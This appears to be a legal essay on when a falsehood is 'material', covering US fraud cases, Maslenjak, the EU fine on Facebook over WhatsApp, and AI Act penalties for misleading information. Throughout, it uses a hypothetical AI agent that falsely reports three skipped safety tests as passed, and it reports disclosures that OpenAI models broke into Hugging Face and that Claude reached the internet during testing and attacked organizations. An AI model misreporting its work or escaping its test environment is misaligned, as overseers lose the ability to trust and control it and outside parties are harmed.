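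Like the First Circuit in *Escobar*, Krause refused to treat awareness of an allegation as knowledge that it is true. She accepted that fifteen years of inaction was evidence that the violations were immaterial, but a jury had to weigh it against the other evidence. The documents were a condition of payment and the only means of checking whether patients belonged in a hospice. The former employees also did not have to explain why the government had kept paying. The trial judge had expected them to, which would have meant questioning officials about decisions that may not have been made by any one person.

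The distinction between suspicion and knowledge is right in principle, since an official who pays despite an accusation he doubts shows only that it did not convince him. But the distinction can make it nearly impossible to infer from payment that a falsehood was immaterial. The Second Circuit, in a case that Krause cites, reasoned that before the parties exchange evidence and a court rules, a relator's claims are "just that – allegations". On that view, an agency could investigate for years without announcing a conclusion and never be said to know the truth. This problem did not arise in Trinity because the Highway Administration put its conclusion in a memorandum.

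Krause also had to address her own court's decision in *Petratos v. Genentech* (2017). Petratos accused Genentech of withholding data about the risks of its cancer drug Avastin for certain patients. He disclosed his evidence to the Food and Drug Administration, which left the drug's approval in place and added three more uses over the next six years. The Third Circuit found no materiality. Krause distinguished the case because Petratos had conceded that the government would have paid the claims even with full knowledge of the violations, which left a jury nothing to decide about what the government would have done.

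The two opinions are harder to reconcile on the government's decision not to join a relator's suit. In *Petratos* the Third Circuit counted that decision against the relator. In 2023 Krause called such a decision "at best, of minimal relevance", because the Act invites private citizens to proceed on their own when the government declines. If declining to join a suit reveals little about what a paying agency cares about, joining one, as the government did against Triple Canopy, should not reveal much more.

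### Paying for reasons other than indifference

An official who knows the truth may still have to pay. The Taxpayers Against Fraud Education Fund (2022) gave the Third Circuit examples in the hospice case. Medicare processes so many claims that it pays first and looks for fraud afterwards, a practice known as "pay and chase". In a Mississippi case, officials followed the same policy with a small hospital because closing it would have left the community without hospital care nearby. After a fraud in a Harvard project to reform the Russian economy, a judge thought the American aid agency might have continued the project to save what it could of the work and dealt with the wrongdoers later. The federal government kept paying a New York village because a contract required it to.

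The organization also listed four cases in which companies paid between $30 million and $155 million to settle fraud allegations while the government was still buying from them. These settlements are weaker evidence than the organization suggests, because companies settle to avoid the risk of triple damages, and a settlement does not establish that the alleged violations were material. But they show that the government sometimes pursues a contractor while still paying it, so payment alone is poor evidence that the government was indifferent to the violations.

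The Ninth Circuit had relied on similar reasons in July 2017, when it revived the suit over Gilead's HIV drugs. The court noted that officials might have had other reasons for leaving the drugs on the market, and that Gilead might have obtained the drugs' approval by fraud. The payments also came after Gilead had stopped using the unapproved ingredient, so they were weak evidence that the government would have paid for drugs containing it. Higginbotham considered each of these points two months later and found that none applied to Trinity, which was still selling the disputed design.

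*Marshall v. Woodward* (2015), an earlier case that he discussed, shows when the inference is strongest. Two employees told government investigators that a company was not following its own specifications for a helicopter part. During the inquiry, another employee made a false statement about the manufacturing process. The investigator said the statement had not misled him, and the government kept buying the part for helicopters after learning how the company really made it. The Seventh Circuit concluded that the false statements were immaterial. The inference was strong there because officials had investigated the facts, had a choice, and were buying the same part made in the same way.

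A company's response to discovering a false report by its AI agent would often be weaker evidence of whether the falsehood was material. Suppose the reviewer learns a month after release that three safety tests never ran, and leaves the model in service. Customers may depend on it by then, and withdrawing it may cost far more than postponing the release would have. The reviewer may also be running the missing tests before deciding. Leaving the model in service for either reason doesn't show that an honest report would have made no difference a month earlier. If the reviewer instead ran the tests, found nothing wrong and recorded that the release would have gone ahead without them, the agent's defenders would have evidence close to the Highway Administration's memorandum.

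### When the lie sets the price

Some falsehoods affect how much the government pays, not only whether it pays. In *Ruckh v. Salus Rehabilitation* (2020), a nurse accused a group of nursing homes of "upcoding", or billing Medicare for more care than patients had received. A jury agreed, and the judgment came to about $350 million. The trial judge threw it out, but the Eleventh Circuit reinstated most of it. As the Taxpayers Against Fraud Education Fund explains in its brief, the court held that a reasonable jury could find upcoding material because it directly changed how much the homes received.

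The court in Ruckh could make that point without a history of refused claims. A buyer who pays an hourly bill that lists too many hours has overpaid, whatever it did with earlier bills. In the Halliburton headcount case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit saw no link between the false numbers and the company's charges. Government auditors had also looked into the relator's allegations and disallowed none of the costs, and the company kept receiving a fee for exceptional performance.

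But price does not resolve every case. On his lawyers' instructions, Trinity's relator calculated his damages by treating each altered head as scrap metal. Higginbotham pointed out that the government had kept reimbursing states for the heads at the old price, which suggested that it valued them just as much as before.

### Bills and cases in 2025 and 2026

The Fourth Circuit's 2025 near but-for rule is harder to satisfy than Shedd's test, under which a falsehood need only be capable of influencing payment. A falsehood about whether guards can shoot would probably satisfy both, but one about a more clerical item among the twenty responsibilities at Al Asad, such as computerizing personnel systems, might satisfy only Shedd's.

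One of the four appeals decisions that Gibson Dunn singles out from the first half of 2026 bears on Shedd's use of the cover-up, though none of the four turned on materiality. The Fourth Circuit revived a suit alleging that the drug manufacturer Forest Laboratories had misreported its prices to Medicaid. The company had asked the agency to change the wording of a pricing rule, and the agency had refused. The court inferred that the company knew, or recklessly ignored, a substantial risk that its figures were false. A defendant's conduct can therefore help to prove scienter even where it is little evidence of what the government would have done.

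Many disputes end without a ruling on materiality. In February 2026 two asphalt companies agreed to pay $30 million over road projects in Ohio. The Justice Department alleged that for more than a decade they had repeatedly skipped required tests of their asphalt mixes and submitted results copied from earlier ones. The allegations closely resemble the case of the AI agent and its three tests. Because the companies settled, no court had to decide whether the tests mattered, or whether the state's years of payments had any bearing on materiality when it did not know the results were copied.

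The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4976* (2026) would add to the state's false claims law that a decision to pay a claim "despite actual knowledge of fraud or falsity" is not "dispositive" of materiality, and neither is a decision to forgo a refund. The bill reached a House committee in April. LegiList's *SF 4786* (2026), a tracking page, lists the Senate version as in committee, with its latest action on March 25.

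The clause would change less than it appears to. *Escobar* already treats payment with knowledge as very strong but not conclusive evidence, and Higginbotham said the same before ruling for Trinity. A Minnesota judge could comply with the clause and still end the case after finding the other evidence too weak to outweigh the payments. The clause would mainly prevent judges from treating payment as decisive, as the trial judge did in the Care Alternatives case. The reference to refunds is more useful, because *Escobar* discusses only payment and leaves open how to treat an agency that learns the truth after paying and doesn't seek a refund.

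## Maslenjak v. United States (2017): a lie that must have played a part in the result

Prosecutors who seek to take away someone's citizenship because of a lie must prove a closer link between the lie and the decision than a relator must under the False Claims Act. Justice Kagan wrote for six of the nine Supreme Court justices in *Maslenjak v. United States* (2017) that the lie must have played some role in the grant of citizenship. But she asked how the truth would have affected a reasonable official, so nobody has to reconstruct the thinking of the officer who approved the application.

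### The husband's war service

Divna Maslenjak, an ethnic Serb from Bosnia, sought refugee status in 1998 with her husband, Ratko, and their two children. She told an American official under oath that the family feared mistreatment in Bosnia from Muslims, because they were Serbs, and from Serbs, because Ratko had hidden in Serbia for about five years to avoid serving in the Bosnian Serb army. In fact he had been an officer in that army, in a brigade that took part in the massacre of some 8,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica.

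The family moved to the United States in 2000, and six years later Maslenjak applied for citizenship. Question 23 on the form asked whether she had ever given an official false or misleading information while applying for an immigration benefit. Question 24 asked whether she had ever lied to an official to get into the country. She answered "no" to both under oath and became a citizen in August 2007.

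Maslenjak's husband was convicted a month later of concealing his military service, as Judge Gibbons (2019) recounts in *United States v. Divna Maslenjak*. She used her new citizenship to file a petition on his behalf. At his immigration hearing in 2009, she admitted that he had served. Prosecutors then charged her with unlawfully procuring her own citizenship. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict her even if her false answers had not influenced the decision to make her a citizen. They convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to two years of probation and revoked her citizenship. The Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction.

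### What it means to get something illegally

Under the statute, a person commits a crime by knowingly procuring anyone's naturalization "contrary to law". Maslenjak had broken a separate law against false statements under oath in naturalization proceedings. Neither law mentions materiality. The government argued that anyone who broke the second law in the course of becoming a citizen had procured citizenship contrary to law, even if the lie could not have affected the outcome. At the Supreme Court's oral argument, Maslenjak's lawyer, Christopher Landau, pointed out how much this reading added to the penalty. The false statement alone carries up to five years in prison, while procuring citizenship unlawfully carries up to 25 and automatic loss of citizenship.

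Kagan thought the government's reading didn't match how people use English. Someone who hears that John obtained a painting illegally will imagine that he stole it or paid with a forged check. Nobody would say this just because John made an illegal turn while driving to the auction. Likewise, an applicant who fills out her citizenship papers in a government office with a knife in her handbag breaks the law while obtaining citizenship, but the knife doesn't help her obtain it.

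The government tried to exclude such cases by limiting the statute to laws about naturalization. Kagan found no such limit in the text, and the government didn't apply it consistently, since it also wanted the statute to cover bribery. At oral argument, Justice Ginsburg had asked, "how can an immaterial statement procure naturalization?" The government's lawyer, Robert Parker, answered that Congress cared that applicants had lied, whatever the lie was about. He also argued that one deliberate lie under oath casts doubt on an applicant's other answers.

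Parker's argument is reasonable for an examiner who has to decide whom to believe. Kagan objected that the law on who may become a citizen does not disqualify an applicant for every lie. A lie told out of embarrassment, for example, falls outside the false-testimony clause discussed in *Kungys*. On the government's reading, officials could have to grant citizenship to a person who told such a lie, then revoke it the next day for the same lie.

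The form also asks whether applicants have ever committed an offence for which they were not arrested. Chief Justice Roberts said at the argument that he had once driven at 60 miles an hour in a 55 zone, and asked whether the government could take away his citizenship 20 years after he answered "no". Parker said that it could, if it proved that he had deliberately lied. Roberts feared that officials could then denaturalize almost anyone, for reasons that had nothing to do with the form. Critics of Section 1001 make a similar complaint about small lies, but losing citizenship is a far heavier penalty. The Justice Department (2026) announced in October that it had filed denaturalization actions against 40 people in six weeks, all of them accused of serious offences.

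### Two routes to proof, and a defence

Kagan then explained how prosecutors can prove the causal link when the illegal act is a false statement. The simpler way is to show that the concealed fact was itself disqualifying. For example, applicants must have been in the United States for more than half of the five years before they apply, so an applicant who hid trips that put her below that minimum would have been denied if she had told the truth. So would an applicant who hid a conviction for an aggravated felony.

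The other route is for lies that kept officials from discovering something else, and it has two steps. First, the concealed fact must have been relevant enough to the requirements for citizenship that it would have prompted reasonable officials to investigate. Second, the investigation "would predictably have disclosed" a disqualifying fact. Prosecutors do not have to show that investigators would definitely have found it. Kagan reasoned that evidence of what an investigation would have found disappears over the years, and that the applicant is to blame because her lie obstructed the investigation.

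The words "would predictably have disclosed" come from Scalia's discussion of materiality in *Kungys*. Kagan made them part of a causal test and added a stricter first step. Scalia had said that a lie need not be more likely than not to prevent an investigation. Kagan requires that reasonable officials *would* have investigated, so a true answer with a 30% chance of prompting an inquiry would probably not be enough. She gave no figure for how likely disclosure must be at the second step. Her later phrase "objective likelihood" suggests that a one-in-five chance would be too low, but courts could still disagree about where the line is.

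Even if prosecutors prove both steps, the applicant has a complete defence if she shows that she was qualified for citizenship. Kagan relied on a part of Scalia's opinion in *Kungys* that allowed a similar rebuttal of the government's case. Only three justices had supported that part, but six now endorsed the idea for criminal cases. Kagan wrote that the Supreme Court had never read a statute to strip citizenship from someone who met the requirements for it.

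### A reasonable official instead of the real one

A causal test would ordinarily require evidence of what the officer who handled the application would have done if he or she had known the truth. Kagan considered that "beside the point". Congress has listed the requirements for citizenship, and officials must approve applicants who meet them and refuse those who don't. A rejected applicant can ask a court to decide the matter for itself. Because officials have so little discretion, a jury should ask how the real facts would have affected "a reasonable government official properly applying naturalization law", whether the applicant's own officer was lax or hostile.

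An objective test lets a jury answer the question years later. The officer may have died or forgotten the interview, and even a good witness could only guess about a decision he never had to make. The jury instead compares the true facts with the legal requirements. For a long absence or a felony conviction, travel or court records may be enough. The investigation route is harder because someone has to work out what an inquiry would have found, but that depends mostly on what there was to find.

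The approach works only if rules govern the decision. In *Escobar* the agency could choose whether to pay, so it made sense to look at its behavior. The reviewer who read the AI agent's false report about three skipped safety tests could face either kind of decision. If company policy forbids releasing a model that fails any of the three, investigators can run the tests on a saved copy and see whether a reasonable reviewer would have had to stop the release. Those results would be better evidence than immigration officials usually have. If the policy tells the reviewer to use judgment in weighing the results, reasonable reviewers could reach different decisions, and the objective test would be much less conclusive.

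### Maslenjak's lie under the two routes

At oral argument, Justice Ginsburg wondered why the lie about Ratko was not "obviously material". The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Sixth Circuit to decide whether the faulty jury instruction had affected the verdict. In November 2019, Judge Gibbons ruled that prosecutors had not shown beyond a reasonable doubt that a properly instructed jury would have convicted Maslenjak, and she ordered a new trial.

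Under the first route, the fact that Maslenjak concealed was her earlier dishonesty. In *Kungys*, Scalia had refused to consider how officials would have reacted on discovering that an applicant had lied before. Here the form asked about earlier lies, so the earlier lie was itself the fact she misrepresented. It would have disqualified her if she had told it to obtain an immigration benefit, but the trial never addressed why she told it. Gibbons accepted that jurors could infer a reason from a lie that was central to the refugee application. But Maslenjak might have lied because she was embarrassed by her husband's unit or afraid that someone would retaliate against her family, and her fear of persecution by Muslims seemed to be a legitimate reason to seek refuge.

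A company that relies on an AI agent's reports could benefit from the device in questions 23 and 24. If the agent must state before each release whether any of its earlier reports were wrong, a false "no" conceals the earlier falsehood itself. An investigator could then ask how the reviewer should have responded to learning of that falsehood, a question that Scalia's reading of *Kungys* would otherwise rule out.

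The investigation route failed at its second step. The officer who interviewed Maslenjak had testified that a "yes" to either question would have led to further investigation, which Gibbons thought would probably have exposed the lie about Ratko's service. But being married to a soldier does not disqualify anyone from citizenship, and prosecutors had pointed to no fact that would. This part of the ruling is open to doubt because Gibbons did not discuss whether the false refugee story made Maslenjak's admission to the country unlawful. Kagan had suggested that officials might have looked into the circumstances of that admission. Landau had told the justices that the basis for her refugee status was the main dispute at trial. The jurors had sent the judge a note asking about it.

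Other defendants have gained less from the new rule. Gibbons distinguished *United States v. Haroon* (2017), in which the Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had lied in answer to the same two questions and did not dispute that he had done so to obtain immigration benefits. Beatrice Munyenyezi, convicted over lies about her conduct during the Rwandan genocide, also relied on *Maslenjak*, as Judge Kayatta (2021) explained for the First Circuit. The court refused to overturn her conviction because the old jury instructions had not prejudiced her, according to Justia's *Munyenyezi v. United States* (2021). Taking part in genocide itself bars a person from citizenship, so a lie that hid it would satisfy the first route.

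### The separate opinions

Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed that the statute requires causation but thought the Supreme Court should have stopped there. He wrote that the majority had added two new tests, one with two parts, and a new defence, even though the parties had mainly argued about materiality and lower courts had not yet tried out any of these details. Kagan replied that prosecutors, defendants and trial judges needed to know more than that the statute "has something to do with causation". Both cited the same appeals court's complaint that the law was "maddening", Kagan to show the need for clear guidance and Gorsuch to show what had happened when the justices tried to provide too much in *Kungys*.

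Justice Alito would have required only that the lie have a natural tendency to influence the decision. He imagined eight co-workers drawing lots for football tickets, one of whom puts his name in the hat twice and wins. Alito would say that the winner procured the tickets contrary to the rules, even though he might have won with a single slip. In another example, a world-record holder takes a banned drug and wins an Olympic race that she would probably have won without it.

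The lottery example is a good argument against requiring proof of but-for causation. With nine slips in the hat, there is an even chance that the winning slip was the extra one, and nobody can tell whether it was. The runner example is a better challenge to Kagan, because the runner resembles a qualified applicant who lies, and Kagan's defence would let that applicant keep her citizenship. But sports officials disqualify runners for doping however fast they are. The nearest equivalent in citizenship law is the false-testimony clause, which covers only some lies.

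### Between a possible effect and an actual one

Suppose an applicant states on her written form that she spent 1,200 of the past five years' 1,826 days in the United States. The true figure is 1,000. She left out several short trips to see her former husband because she was embarrassed about them. The law required at least 914 days, so she qualified anyway, and an investigation would have found nothing else that disqualified her.

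The false figure passes the natural-tendency test for the same reason that Xian Hua Chen's false arrival date did. The lie would not support a conviction under *Maslenjak*, because the real figure did not disqualify her and an official who checked her passport would have found only that she was eligible. Her reason for lying matters, because if she had repeated the figure aloud under oath to gain citizenship, the false-testimony clause would have made her ineligible.

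If she had spent only 800 days in the country, the lie would count under *Maslenjak* even if her own officer approved every application without reading it. It would not count under a full actual-effect test, because that officer would have approved her anyway. That test would also require proof that an investigation would have uncovered a disqualifying fact, whereas Kagan accepts proof that it predictably would have.

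Visa officers apply a looser rule. The Insightful Immigration Blog quotes the State Department's manual, which requires only that a misrepresentation had "the capacity of foreclosing further investigation". A lie can therefore be enough to keep someone out of the country but not enough to convict them of procuring citizenship unlawfully.

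## Facebook and WhatsApp (2017): a European fine for a falsehood that had not changed the decision

In Maslenjak's case, jurors had to decide years afterwards what an official would have done if told the truth. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, faced a similar question about Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, but its officials had largely answered it in writing before they approved the merger in 2014, because they had also analysed the deal on the assumption that something Facebook told them was wrong. In 2017 the Commission concluded that the information had been wrong but had not affected the approval, and it fined Facebook €110 million.

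### What Facebook told the Commission

Facebook notified the Commission of the deal in August 2014. One question was whether Facebook could automatically match a person's WhatsApp account to their Facebook account, which would let it combine what it knew about that person from both services. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), Facebook stated on the notification form that it would be unable to match accounts reliably, and it repeated this in September in reply to a written request. The Commission approved the merger on October 3, and the deal closed three days later.

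In June 2016 Facebook sent the European Commission a paper about planned product improvements. The paper described a form of matching as "not widely available in 2014", according to the Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer*. That wording left open the possibility that some matching had been available. Four weeks later the Commission formally demanded information. In August WhatsApp announced new terms that allowed it to link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. Users who objected had to opt out, according to Bird & Bird's *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts*.

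The Commission found that automatic matching was technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this. In March 2017 Facebook acknowledged that its information had been incorrect or misleading and that it had been negligent. Facebook did not intend to appeal, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU Commission fines Facebook €110m for providing misleading information* (2017). The decision therefore gives only the Commission's reading of the law, not a court's.

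### The "even if" assessment

In 2014 the Commission examined three markets. In messaging, it found that WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger were not close competitors and that people would still have plenty of other apps. In social networking, it considered the two companies distant competitors at most. In online advertising, it reasoned that other firms would keep selling targeted advertisements and that much of the user data that advertisers value would remain outside Facebook's exclusive control. For each market, officials also asked whether the conclusion would hold if Facebook could match users after all, and decided that it would. Because of this assessment, which the Commission calls an "even if" assessment, it concluded in 2017 that the false information, "albeit relevant", had not affected the outcome.

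The officials' analysis is better evidence than most of the American courts had, because they wrote it before anyone had accused Facebook of misleading them. Neither hindsight nor a wish to punish the company could have influenced it. But officials who believe a scenario is impossible may examine it less thoroughly than one they expect. In 2017 the Commission was also assessing its own earlier work. By then the companies had been under common ownership for more than two years, and a different answer would have been awkward.

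The European consumer organization BEUC called the Commission's refusal to revise the approval "very disappointing". BEUC argued in *Facebook/WhatsApp merger* that the Commission had not looked closely enough at how a merger between two data-rich companies might harm consumers. That criticism of the 2014 analysis would stand even if Facebook had told the truth. BEUC also said that Facebook had misled the Commission to hide its plans for users' data. The Commission found only that Facebook was "at least negligent" and left open whether the company had acted on purpose.

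Facebook's false statement would not have been material under an actual-effect test. It probably would have been material under the natural-tendency test, because an official who hears that matching is not feasible may well stop considering what would happen if it were feasible.

### What the fine requires

The Commission imposed the fine under Article 14(1) of the EU Merger Regulation, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004). The article allows the Commission to fine a company up to 1% of its turnover (annual revenue) if the company "intentionally or negligently" supplies incorrect or misleading information in a merger notification or in reply to a request. It does not require that the information was important or that officials believed it. In the Commission's view, companies must provide accurate information whether or not it affects the outcome.

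The importance of the information affects the size of the fine. Article 14(3) requires the Commission to consider the "nature, gravity and duration" of the infringement. Facebook had committed two infringements, one on the form and one in its reply, and the Commission considered both serious because they had kept it from having all the relevant information. It also found that Facebook knew user matching was relevant to the review. In Facebook's favour, it had cooperated, admitted the infringement, and waived its rights to a hearing and to see the Commission's file. The Commission thus considered relevance when setting the fine, whereas American courts use materiality to decide whether someone has broken the law at all.

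The fine was much larger than past ones. In 1999 the Commission had fined the drug company Sanofi €50,000 under older rules, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information* (2017). The fine on Facebook was the first of its kind under the 2004 regulation.

### Leaving the merger in place

The Commission also has a separate power, under Articles 6(3)(a) and 8(6)(a), to revoke a clearance that is "based on incorrect information for which one of the undertakings is responsible" or that a company obtained by deceit. ("Undertakings" are businesses.) It can then review the merger again without the usual deadlines.

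Revocation, unlike a fine, requires a link between the false information and the approval. But for incorrect information, the revocation rule refers only to responsibility, so the Commission could apparently revoke an approval because of an innocent error for which it could not impose a fine. It makes sense for the two to differ, because a fine punishes a company's conduct, which is just as careless whether or not officials catch the mistake, while revocation corrects a decision. If the decision would have been the same on the true facts, there may be nothing to correct.

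It is less clear how close the link must be, because "based on" could mean that the approval would have failed without the information, or only that the information was one of several grounds. The Commission explained that its approval rested on "a number of elements going beyond automated user matching" and that the "even if" assessment covered the rest. That explanation holds under both readings only if the false statement played no real part in the approval. The Commission did not have to settle the point, since under the regulation it "may" revoke an approval. Mondaq's *European Commission fines Facebook US$122 million for providing inaccurate information* describes the outcome as a decision not to use that power.

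The company whose AI agent reported three skipped safety tests as passed could divide its rules in the same way. It could treat the false report as a breach that calls for retraining or restricting the agent, and withdraw the model only if the release had depended on those tests. A reviewer could make it easier to tell whether the release depended on them by recording, before each release, whether the model would still be acceptable if particular results turned out to be wrong.

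### The AI Act's rules on false information

The EU's AI Act uses much of the same language. Paragraph 1(b) of the official text in the European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines on a provider of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, if it "intentionally or negligently" supplied "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum matters only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover.

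Article 99(5) covers false replies to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organizations that certify products. The maximum fine is 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher for most companies. The paragraph itself does not mention intent or negligence. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* shows that it remains in the amended Act.

Neither provision requires the information to be material, unlike California's SB 53, which applies to "materially" false or misleading statements by AI developers.

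The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. Under the new Article 75c(4), a company that misleads the AI Office in reply to a request faces the fines in Article 99(5). A company need not answer an informal request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. An answer to a formal demand must also be complete.

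The amendment also separates fines from reopening a case. When a company under investigation offers binding commitments, the AI Office can accept them and close the case, but Article 75b allows the Office to reopen it if the decision was "based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information".

| Provision | Falsehoods covered | Consequence | Must the falsehood have contributed to a decision? |
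|---|---|---|---|
| Merger Regulation, Article 14(1)(a) and (b) | Incorrect or misleading information, supplied intentionally or negligently | Fine of up to 1% of turnover | No |
| Merger Regulation, Articles 6(3)(a) and 8(6)(a) | Incorrect information for which a company is responsible, or deceit | Commission may revoke its approval | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 101(1)(b) | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information from a general-purpose model provider, supplied intentionally or negligently | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No |
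| AI Act, Articles 99(5) and 75c(4) | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to authorities | Fine of up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million | No |
| AI Act, Article 75b(c) | Incomplete, incorrect or misleading information from the company | AI Office may reopen a closed case | Yes |

### OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The July amendment postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028, but not the fines for false information.

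Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the first serious occasion to use the new powers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said officials had only requested information so far and were assessing the replies. The reports contain no accusation that either company gave a false answer, and the Commission has fined neither.

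The replies could matter even if the Act does not cover the hacks themselves. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers what happened, partly because it exempts research. But Article 101 lists misleading information separately from breaches of the Act's other rules. A company might therefore owe a fine for a misleading account of an incident that was not itself a violation, much as Boffil-Rivera's conviction for lying survived even though the gun charge did not. The company could answer that the Commission had no power to ask about exempt research, and no court has ruled on that.

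A company may also use an AI agent to draft its reply. Under Article 91(5), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lawyers may answer for a provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they send. It would presumably also be responsible for an AI agent's draft. If the draft reported skipped tests as passed, the Commission could ask whether the company's staff had been careless in sending it without checking the logs, and would not have to prove that the agent knew the tests had been skipped.

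### Harmless mistakes

An obvious objection to these rules is that they punish harmless errors. JD Supra's *EU Commission Fines Facebook EUR 110 million* calls the fines "draconian" even where the information did not affect the outcome. Read literally, Article 14 would cover a company that carelessly gave the wrong address for one of its offices.

The requirement of fault answers part of this complaint, because a company that took reasonable care has not broken the rule even if its information was wrong. But negligence is much easier to prove than the knowing and willful falsehood that Section 1001 requires, and busy people often make careless mistakes.

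The rest of the answer depends on the size of the fine. The Merger Regulation caps fines for false information at 1% of turnover, against 10% for completing a merger without approval. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. Providers of general-purpose AI models have weaker protection, because Article 101 of the AI Act sets the same 3% maximum for a misleading reply as for breaking the Act's substantive rules. A provider with €20 billion in revenue could in theory be fined €600 million for either. The article requires the fine to be proportionate, but the authority that the company misled decides what is proportionate, at least until the case reaches a court.

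If the law had required proof of an actual effect, Facebook would have escaped the fine only because the Commission had been careful. That is a good reason not to require such proof, but it doesn't justify doing without a materiality requirement altogether. A rule covering only information that could have influenced the review would still have applied to Facebook's false statement, but not to the wrong office address. The drawback is that such a rule would add a dispute to every case, since companies would argue that the question they answered falsely had never been important.

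## Kousisis v. United States (2025): the standard for wire fraud left open

American prosecutors must prove materiality in every wire fraud case, whereas the European Commission can fine a company for false information without showing that the information mattered. In 2025 the Supreme Court made the materiality requirement more important by ruling in Kousisis v. United States that a defendant can be guilty of wire fraud without intending to cost the victim money. The justices did not decide what makes a lie material in such a case, and two of them disagreed about whether the lie in Kousisis was material.

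Wire fraud means using electronic communications to carry out a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. It carries up to 20 years in prison.

### The paint supplier

The Supreme Court's *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) concerned repairs to two Philadelphia landmarks, the Girard Point Bridge and the 30th Street Station. Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for Alpha Painting and Construction. One joint venture that included Alpha won a $70.3 million contract for the bridge, and another won a $15 million subcontract for the station. Federal grants covered much of the cost, and in return Pennsylvania's transportation department, PennDOT, required bidders to commit 6% of the bridge contract and 7% of the station contract to a "disadvantaged business", a small firm owned and controlled by socially and economically disadvantaged people.

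Kousisis told PennDOT that Alpha would buy about $6.4 million of paint supplies from Markias, a firm that qualified. But Markias supplied no paint. Kousisis negotiated with the real suppliers, who billed Markias. Markias added a few percent and forwarded the bills to Kousisis, who wrote one check for the markup and another for the paint. Markias made about $170,000, while Alpha's gross profit on the projects exceeded $20 million.

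PennDOT liked the painting and paid for it. A jury later convicted Kousisis and Alpha of wire fraud, and Kousisis was sentenced to nearly six years in prison. They argued that they had not defrauded PennDOT of anything because it had received full value for its money.

All nine justices upheld the convictions. Justice Barrett, writing for seven of them, started with the statute, which covers schemes to "obtain" money by false pretenses and does not mention loss. Even a collector who pays six figures for a sculpture has obtained it. Barrett then turned to the common law. In 1840 Maine's highest court upheld the conviction of a man who had traded a horse for a colt and five dollars by pretending it was a particular horse called "the Charley". His claim that his horse was just as good was no defence. Victims who sued for damages did have to prove financial loss, because those suits were meant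 to compensate them.

The wire fraud statute still protects only money and property. Barrett noted that tricking a regulator into granting a gaming license is not wire fraud. Lying to a federal agency can, however, violate Section 1001. If an AI agent filed a false safety report only to get a reviewer's approval, that would probably not be wire fraud either.

Alpha warned that the ruling would turn every lie that helps close a sale into a federal crime. Barrett answered that the "demanding" materiality requirement would exclude many such lies.

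### Why fraud requires materiality but not reliance

That requirement comes from *Neder*, the 1999 case on mail, wire and bank fraud. None of the three statutes mentions materiality. The Supreme Court inferred the requirement from the word "fraud", which Congress had borrowed from the common law. The statute in *Wells*, on false statements to banks, does not use that word and has no materiality requirement.

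The statutes punish a fraudulent scheme even if it fails, so *Neder* did not read reliance and damages into the word "fraud", although a person suing for deceit had to prove both. Justice Gorsuch added in *Kousisis* that prosecutors must still prove that the defendant *intended* the victim to rely on the lie.

*Neder* did not settle what "material" means. It contains both the natural-tendency wording and the Restatement's definition, which turns on what a reasonable person, or the actual recipient, would consider important.

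### Four ways to define a material lie

Barrett began with *Escobar*'s phrase about the recipient's "likely or actual behavior", then gave several tests for materiality that were more specific. Under one, from an 1839 case, a lie is material if it was "an inducement or motive" for the transaction. She said this resembled a but-for standard. Another test came from the Restatement, and the last was the government's "essence of the bargain" test, which takes its name from a footnote in *Escobar*. She did not choose among them, because Kousisis and Alpha had not disputed that their lie was material.

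Surprisingly, the defendants preferred the Restatement's looser test, and the government proposed the stricter one. These positions make sense as tactics, because the government wanted to reassure the justices that wire fraud would still have limits without a loss requirement, and the defendants wanted to show that materiality was too weak a limit. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the government argues for a looser test in civil cases.

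Barrett's comparison with but-for causation is hard to reconcile with *Neder* if it means that the lie must have actually deceived the victim. She may have meant that the lie would have changed the victim's decision if the victim had believed it. Even then, a "motive" is easier to prove than a but-for cause, because a buyer can have several motives, and the others might have been enough to persuade the buyer.

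The table shows how these definitions and the natural-tendency test apply to Alpha's lie and to an example from Justice Sotomayor. In her example, a used-car salesman describes the car truthfully but falsely says that another buyer is coming to see it later that day.

| Test | Alpha's paint supplier | The invented rival buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural tendency to influence | Material | Material, since it could hurry the customer |
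| Restatement | Material | Probably material, since the salesman expects the customer to care |
| Inducement or motive | Material | Material if it would help to persuade the customer |
| Essence of the bargain | Disputed | Probably immaterial, since the car is as described |

The first three tests lead to the same result for Alpha because PennDOT required a commitment to use a disadvantaged business. A bid that admitted Markias would supply nothing would probably have failed. The salesman's lie is harder to classify because it may be the only reason the customer buys that afternoon, yet it has nothing to do with the car.

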